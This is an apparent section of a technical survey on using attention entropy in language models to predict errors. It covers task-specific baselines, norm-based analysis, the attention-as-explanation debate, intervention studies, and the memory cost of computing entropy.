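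Punctuation may instead lower entropy when a model writes code. *Droid* (2025) found that models trained to recognise AI-written code gave much of their attention to symbols such as colons and semicolons, though it describes these results as somewhat noisy. If punctuation also attracts attention when a model writes code, whatever the program does, it would act like an attention sink.

It's unclear whether code as a whole should have a high or low baseline. A file full of brackets and repeated syntax could differ more from a file of numerical constants than from ordinary prose. Separate baselines for names, literals and punctuation would probably be more useful than one for all code.

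### Summaries

The same problem arises with individual sentences in a summary. Suppose a report describes eight branches of a company, five of which lost money. A model has to take all eight into account to write "Most branches lost money". A head that attends equally to one word about each branch has an entropy of 2.08 nats. The model needs only one passage to copy "The Leeds branch lost £2 million", so a head's entropy can be close to zero.

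Both sentences are correct, and their entropy differs only because they cover different amounts of the report. Entropy can also be close to zero when the model copies the loss from the wrong branch. A detector that treats sharp attention as a sign of confidence would then score the wrong figure above the correct generalisation.

Copying also lowered the attention entropy of the summarisation models PEGASUS and BART, as described earlier. A dataset whose summaries reuse the source's wording should therefore have a lower baseline than one whose summaries rephrase it, even with the same model and article length. Instructing the model to quote or rephrase the source could have a similar effect.

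There is little direct evidence on summarisation from recent language models. Nawrot and colleagues left it out of their study because automatic scores for summaries are unreliable. RULER uses word counting as a stand-in, since it also requires a model to combine information from the whole text. Word counting had the highest entropy of the five kinds of task in *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, which supports the expectation that broad summaries raise entropy. But counting words is a much narrower task than deciding what matters in a report, and it doesn't involve copying well-chosen sentences, as summarising can.

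### Scoring an answer against its own task

The obvious correction is to compare each answer with others from the same task. If $\mu$ is the average attention entropy for that task at a similar length and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the corrected score is

$$z=\frac{H-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In this invented example, a model adds up figures from one set of documents and summarises another. Each document is about 1,000 tokens long, and answers within each task are similar in length. One new sum is wrong and one new summary is right. The table compares a fixed threshold of 2.8 nats with a threshold of 1.5 on the corrected score.

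| | Sum | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy for the task (nats) | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Standard deviation (nats) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Entropy of the new answer (nats) | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Decision at 2.8 nats | Accept | Flag |
| Corrected score $z$ | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Decision at $z=1.5$ | Flag | Accept |
| Correct decision | Flag | Accept |

The fixed threshold misclassifies both answers. No other fixed threshold would classify both correctly, because the correct summary has higher entropy than the incorrect sum. The corrected score classifies both correctly because 2.6 nats is unusually high for a sum and 3.0 nats is slightly low for a summary.

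Matching the length of the text is as important as matching the task. *The Deterministic Horizon* found that the number of positions needed to cover 95% of the attention in Llama-3.3-70B grew from about 32 in texts of 2,000 tokens to about 140 in texts of 32,000, roughly in proportion to the square root of the length. Nawrot and colleagues also found that models needed to attend to more tokens in longer texts. To keep the loss in performance at about 20%, models needed about 1,600 tokens in texts of 16,000 and about 3,200 in texts of 64,000.

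If the effective number of positions also grows with the square root of length, attention entropy rises by 0.35 nats each time the text doubles. That is half as fast as the maximum, so neither raw entropy nor the divergence from uniform would stay constant. A better approach is to estimate the effect of length separately for each task, by fitting a line to a sample of answers:

$$\mu(t)=\alpha+\gamma\ln t$$

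The slope $\gamma$ would be 0 for the selective head described earlier and 1 for the diffuse one. Suppose the next article in the invented example has 4,000 tokens and $\gamma$ is 0.5 for summaries, so the expected entropy is 3.89 nats. A summary with that entropy would be typical for its length ($z=0$), but it would have $z=1.7$ against the average for 1,000-token articles, which is enough to flag it.

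The correction can also be applied to each head separately, to account for the uneven shifts described in *FlexPrefill*. For Llama-3.1-8B, this requires an average and a standard deviation for each of its 1,024 heads on every task. These can be estimated from a sample of the model's answers, without grading them. A probe that used the corrected values instead of the raw ones might lose less accuracy on new datasets, but the correction would not help if a head's entropy rose with errors on one task and fell with errors on another.

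### What a task baseline cannot correct

The correction removes differences between tasks but doesn't improve the signal within a task. For a single task at a single length, it doesn't change how the answers rank, so AUROC stays the same. If right and wrong summaries have the same distribution of entropy, they will also have the same distribution of $z$.

A high $z$ means only that an answer is unusual for its task. A summary may be unusual because the model lost track of the text, or because it drew on more of the text than most summaries do. Someone has to grade a sample of answers to find out which is more common. In some tasks, it may be more useful to check answers with unusually sharp attention. Neither check will catch an error in which the model attended to the wrong passage with typical entropy.

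Baselines also depend on how tasks are grouped, and a category that is too broad can mislead. Suppose someone pools equal numbers of problems from the four levels in Shang and colleagues' data into a single arithmetic baseline. Ignoring variation within each level, the average entropy is 5.10 and the standard deviation is 0.62. A typical problem at the hardest level then has $z=1.6$ and gets flagged at a threshold of 1.5, whether or not the model solved it. A typical problem at the easiest level has $z=-1.1$, so its entropy could rise far above normal for that level without setting off a warning.

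Narrower categories reduce this problem but leave fewer answers in each. They also don't help when one request contains several tasks. Summarising a company's accounts may involve copying a sentence, adding up four quarters and describing a trend, and each part needs a different baseline. Scoring the parts separately requires a way to tell where each one starts.

The correction can also discard useful information. Suppose a model gets 95% of sums right but 60% of summaries. If $z$ follows a normal distribution in both tasks, a threshold of 1.5 flags about 7% of the answers in each, although summaries are eight times as likely to be wrong. Converting $z$ into the probability that an answer is right therefore still requires graded answers from every task.

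## What attention weights leave out

Normalisation and graded answers can make better use of attention weights, but they can't add information that the weights don't contain. A weight gives the proportion of a token's value vector that a head takes, but not the vector's size or direction, or what later parts of the model do with it.

### Weight times size

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed a norm-based analysis that takes the vector's size into account. Let $f(x_j)$ be token $j$'s value vector after the head's output matrix has prepared it for the residual stream. The head adds $\sum_j a_j f(x_j)$ to the stream, so the size of token $j$'s contribution is

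$$a_j\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

where the norm $\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$ is the vector's geometric length. Suppose a head attends to two tokens:

| Token | Weight | Norm | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 33% |
| "Canberra" | 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 67% |

The attention entropy is only 0.33 nats because most of the weight is on the full stop. But most of the output comes from "Canberra", and the entropy of the tokens' shares of the output is 0.64 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. Attention entropy can also overstate how evenly tokens contribute. If two tokens have equal weights but norms of 0.1 and 10, attention entropy is at its maximum, although 99% of the contribution comes from one token.

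Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and vector norms in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In one head, norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. BERT's input format puts a separator marker after each paragraph, and many heads give this marker a large weight. The marker's norm tended to be small where its weight was large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06, so the weight barely predicted the norm.

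BERT also reduces the influence of common words through the norm rather than the weight. A word's frequency rank (1 being the most common) had a correlation of 0.75 with its norm and 0.06 with its weight. A head could therefore give "the" and "Canberra" equal weight, even though "Canberra" contributes much more to the head's output.

Computing entropy from each token's share of the total vector size, instead of from the attention weights, would account for the size of each token's contribution but not its direction. If two tokens contribute equally large vectors that point in opposite directions, each has a share of 50%, but the vectors cancel and the head's output is zero.

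### Facts from the feed-forward networks

When a model completes "The capital of Australia is", an attention head at "is" may put nearly all its weight on "Australia". If a feed-forward network then supplies the capital, the same attention pattern can precede either the correct answer, "Canberra", or an incorrect one, "Sydney", depending on what the model learned. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* cites research suggesting that feed-forward layers store factual knowledge.

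An error in a feed-forward network can affect attention in later layers, because their queries and keys depend on everything added to the residual stream so far. But an error in the last feed-forward network does not affect the attention weights at that token.

The same paper tested how well attention patterns predict correct completions of Java code by three StarCoder2 models, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. It sorted each head's attention maps into clusters, and a classifier used the cluster labels to predict whether the completion was right. Half the completions were right, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The classifier's accuracy was 55–60% for text strings and true/false values, which the model often can't copy from the code, and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model. But it was also 55–60% for variable names, which do occur earlier in the code, so the low scores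 don't show that correctness is especially hard to predict when the model has to recall content instead of copying it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined whether attention weights show why a model made its prediction. They studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer just before the output. One network gave a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with heavy attention on the word "waste". They found a different set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same 0.01. They argued that it is misleading to present "waste" as the reason if either pattern leads to the same prediction.

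They repeated this search on text classification, question answering and inference tasks. For each text, they looked for the weights that differed most from the original weights while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They often found weights that were almost as different from the originals as two distributions can be. The main exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes. In positive cases, where a few words probably determine the diagnosis, moving the attention did change the prediction.

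The weights also correlated only modestly with another measure of importance, how strongly each word affects the output when attention stays fixed. On film reviews, Kendall's tau between the two was 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the difference, because it mixes information between words before attention is applied. Attention to "was" may then draw partly on information from "waste".

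In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted these correlations but objected to the alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had searched for separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't rule out the first. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so many different weightings are bound to give the same result.

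They then checked whether the tasks needed attention by training the same networks with equal weights on every token. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that were correct with the share of true cases that were flagged.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
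| Short review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the last two tasks from the dispute because attention made so little difference on them. On the others, they gave the learned weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On diabetes, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with uniform weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. The learned weights therefore seem to mark words that matter outside the original model too. But on anaemia the alternative weights did just as well (0.932 against 0.931), so this part of the reply doesn't hold for every task.

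Most of the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output has little bearing on whether attention entropy predicts errors. A probe uses the weights the model computed, so its predictions don't depend on whether other weights would have given the same output. One of Jain and Wallace's tests shuffled the weights at random, which doesn't change the entropy because it only moves the weights to other tokens.

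Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform networks give every token equal attention, so their attention entropy is always at its maximum and depends only on the length of the text. On most tasks, they are still nearly as accurate as networks with learned attention. A model can therefore perform well even when its attention entropy carries no signal about its confidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the same network from different random starting points and found that its attention patterns varied considerably for patients without diabetes, which is another reason to fit a separate probe to each model.

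### What an intervention would have to show

A question about an obscure cricketer might cause both diffuse attention and a wrong answer. Entropy would then predict the error, but sharpening the attention wouldn't supply the fact the model lacks. Van Dijk therefore describes attention divergence as a predictive signal and doesn't claim that it causes errors.

A quantity that researchers can read from a model's internal vectors may have little influence on its output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found a direction in the vectors of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that tracked output entropy. Pushing the vectors along this direction over a range corresponding to 0.93 nats of entropy changed the actual output entropy by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats.

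Researchers would have to sharpen attention and find higher accuracy to show that sharp attention makes answers right. To show that it makes the model confident, they would have to find lower output entropy, and they would also need to measure calibration to check whether that confidence is justified. Both tests need a control in which attention is equally sharp but falls on other tokens, because a gain could come from attention landing in a better place rather than from its sharpness.

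*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tested how the distribution of attention affects models that answer questions about images. It kept the total attention to the image fixed and changed only how the model distributed it. One condition used a pattern from an earlier step of the model's processing, and a control used a pattern with the same entropy at random locations. The paper concludes that the distribution affects the answers. But even an ideal pattern recovered only 49–60% of the answers that the earlier step had helped the model get right, so attention can't account for all of that step's benefit.

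The most direct test of sharpness is in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026). Gong gave 15 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a memory task from psychology called N-back, in which the model reads a list of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter $N$ places earlier. Gong measured success with $d'$, the distance between the model's average scores for matches and non-matches divided by their spread, so guessing gives 0.

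Gong identified the heads that matter most for the task, then sharpened or flattened their attention by changing its temperature. Another intervention left attention unchanged and removed half of the information about which letter each non-target item was.

| Intervention | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads (temperature 0.67) | +0.05 |
| Flatten the same heads (temperature 2) | −0.32 |
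| Remove half of the other items' letter information | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the same dimension | −0.03 |

Sharpening hardly helped because the heads were usually attending to the right letter already. When a model missed a true match, attention was off target in only 16% of cases for $N=2$ and 7–8% for $N=3$ and 4. In 41–57% of misses, the heads attended to the target but their output pointed to the wrong answer. In another 27–43%, their output pointed to the right answer and later layers lost it. Where the heads placed their attention weight doesn't distinguish these misses from successful answers.

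By contrast, in 91–96% of false alarms, where a model wrongly reported a match, a neighbouring item had received more attention than the target. This was usually because the neighbour contained the letter that the head was matching, so sharpening the attention would only strengthen the mistake.

Gong also changed the temperature of every head at once, for $N=2$ and $3$. Mild flattening gave the best result in 19 of 30 combinations of model and $N$, and sharpening in only two. This is good evidence that lower entropy doesn't generally improve accuracy, at least on this task. The experiment didn't test calibration, because $d'$ measures how well the scores separate matches from non-matches, not whether they are accurate as probabilities.

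Attending to the right place can matter a great deal during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) biased a small transformer's attention towards the correct pattern for an artificial task. The model learned the task in under 1,000 steps, whereas without the bias it made almost no progress in 10,000. Sharpness alone seems to be less useful. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models first trained on abstract data developed a few sharp heads that helped with later tasks, but sharpening attention generically didn't provide the same benefits.

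Experiments that switch heads off also give reason not to infer causes from a probe. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery* ranked heads by how strongly their patterns pointed to a right or wrong completion, then zeroed the output of some. Removing a few heads from either end of the ranking raised accuracy, by up to 271 extra correct completions in 2,000. If the ranking reflected causes, removing the heads associated with right completions should have lowered accuracy. Removing hundreds from either end eventually made every prediction wrong.

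The amount of attention a message receives is a poor guide to whether it affects a model's behaviour. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less. The attention figures come from only 36 matched cases.

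Blocking attention to part of a prompt is a better test of whether a model depends on that part than looking at attention weights. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* blocked attention to one part of a puzzle prompt at a time, in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. An encoder-decoder model depended on the worked examples in roughly layers 3 to 17, although its attention entropy was high. The entropy covered only the part of the prompt containing the test puzzle, so it couldn't have reflected attention to the examples.

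None of these experiments both changed attention entropy and measured calibration. An experiment could do this by running the same questions at several attention temperatures and recording accuracy, output entropy and ECE at each. The control would be equally sharp attention to random tokens.

### How attention design moves entropy

Some recent models replace or add to the standard softmax, which can change attention entropy without changing the model's confidence.

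**Built-in sinks.** In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the built-in sink is a learned number $b$ in the softmax:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

When a model has a built-in attention sink, the weights on the tokens add up to less than one, and their entropy depends on how a researcher treats the sink's share. Suppose four tokens get 0.0625 each and the sink gets 0.75. Applying the entropy formula to the four token weights alone gives 0.69 nats. Counting the sink as a fifth outcome gives 0.91 nats, and rescaling the four weights to add up to one gives 1.39 nats.

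**Rescaled softmax.** Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, multiply the softmax weights by a factor $\alpha$ that depends on the current token, and then add the same amount to every weight:

$$a_j=\alpha\,\mathrm{softmax}(s)_j+\frac{\bar\alpha-\alpha}{n}$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is a running average of $\alpha$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this design had higher attention entropy in most layers than either the standard softmax or a built-in sink. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was also higher, at 62.4%, compared with 60.8% for the standard softmax and 61.6% for the built-in sink. Higher entropy went with slightly better answers, the opposite of what we would expect if the confidence interpretation applied between models.

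The formula can also produce negative weights, for which entropy is undefined. If $\alpha=0.9$, $\bar\alpha=0.6$ and $n=1{,}000$, every softmax weight below 0.00033 becomes negative.

A head with a gate on its output has less need of an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which a gate cut the average weight on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. If the same drop occurred in a head whose attention to the rest of the text had an entropy of 4 nats and didn't change, the head's total entropy would rise from 2.82 to 4.00 nats, even though it still read the text in the same way. If the gate were closed, the head would contribute nothing, whatever its entropy.

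**Sliding windows.** Some layers let each token attend only to the most recent tokens. A window of 4,000 tokens limits entropy to at most 8.29 nats, however long the text is. At position 100,000, the diffuse head described earlier would have an entropy of 11.01 nats with full attention and 7.79 nats with the window.

Linear attention layers compress the earlier text into a table of fixed size and update it at every token. Their output can still be written as a sum of value vectors, but the coefficients can be negative and needn't add up to one, so they don't form an attention distribution with an entropy to compute. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, so attention entropy could describe only the other 24.

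*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks* compared several designs in models of about one million parameters on a task of retrieving a planted item from a sequence. One design is a hybrid with three linear layers for every gated softmax layer.

| Design | Softmax layers | Weight on first token | Entropy, 96 tokens (nats) | Entropy, 768 tokens (nats) | Items retrieved, 96 tokens |
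|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 8 | 0.316 | 1.63 | 3.76 | 32.0% |
| Softmax with gate | 8 | 0.261 | 1.40 | 3.39 | 28.1% |
| Hybrid | 2 | 0.183 | 2.25 | 4.26 | 6.0% |

The hybrid's high entropy is not reliable evidence of uncertainty, even though it retrieved no more than the 8.3% of items expected from guessing, because its figure averages two layers rather than the eight averaged for the other models. The comparison between the two softmax models is also unreliable, because the weight on the first token ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 across three training runs of the plain softmax model.

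The training objective alone can greatly change attention weights. When the plain softmax model was trained to predict only the final answer instead of every token, its weight on the first token fell from 0.316 to 0.049, but it still retrieved about as many items (33.3%). A change this large would normally alter attention entropy too, without changing what the model can do.

### Access and the cost of computing entropy

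Commercial services for closed models return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights, so only the company that runs the model can compute its attention entropy. An outsider could run the closed model's answer through an open model, but this would measure the open model's attention entropy, not that of the closed model when it generated the answer.

With an open model, the main obstacle to saving attention weights is memory. Storing every attention weight for a 10,000-token text in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, takes 230 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model. The entropies take only 23 megabytes. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention saves memory by processing the text in blocks and discarding each block's attention weights after using them to sum the value vectors.

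A researcher can avoid storing the weights by processing one layer at a time and keeping only the entropies. This still takes 6.4 gigabytes for the largest step, but there is a way to avoid even that. With $Z=\sum_j e^{s_j}$, the entropy is $\ln Z-\sum_j a_js_j$, as before, and many fast implementations can return $\ln Z$. Since each logit is $s_j=q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$, the remaining term is

$$\sum_j a_js_j=\frac{q}{\sqrt d}\cdot\sum_j a_jk_j$$

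The sum on the right has the same form as an ordinary head's output, with keys in place of values. Running the same fast software again with the keys as values therefore gives the exact entropy without storing any weights. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, $\ln Z$ is 2.41 and the second term is 1.58, which gives the 0.83 nats found earlier. By a rough count, the extra run adds about 15% to the arithmetic for a 10,000-token text in Qwen3-8B. The shortcut doesn't work for models that modify the logits after the dot product.

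Removing the first token takes almost no extra computation. Its weight is $w=e^{s_1}/Z$, and the earlier identity for splitting off the first token then gives the entropy of the rest. But the last step divides by $1-w$, so at $w=0.999$ it magnifies rounding errors a thousandfold.

Probes that use only the answer need even less memory. For a 300-token answer after a 10,000-token prompt, storing all the attention weights at the answer tokens takes about 7 gigabytes, and reducing each row to an entropy immediately takes far less. Ostmeier and colleagues note that averaging over each section of the text also saves memory, because it leaves one number per head and section.

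Recomputing the weights after generation carries another risk, because different attention software can produce different internal values. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) compared implementations on Qwen3.6-27B with a 171-token input. The model's internal vectors under FlashAttention 4 had a similarity of 0.87 to 0.97 to those under FlashAttention 2, where 1 means the same direction. Two slower implementations stayed above 0.9999. The discrepancy appeared only when the model read a whole text at once, and it did not change the generated text. In Qwen3-8B, all four implementations agreed up to rounding. A researcher who generates text with one implementation and recomputes attention with another should first check that the two agree on a few short texts.
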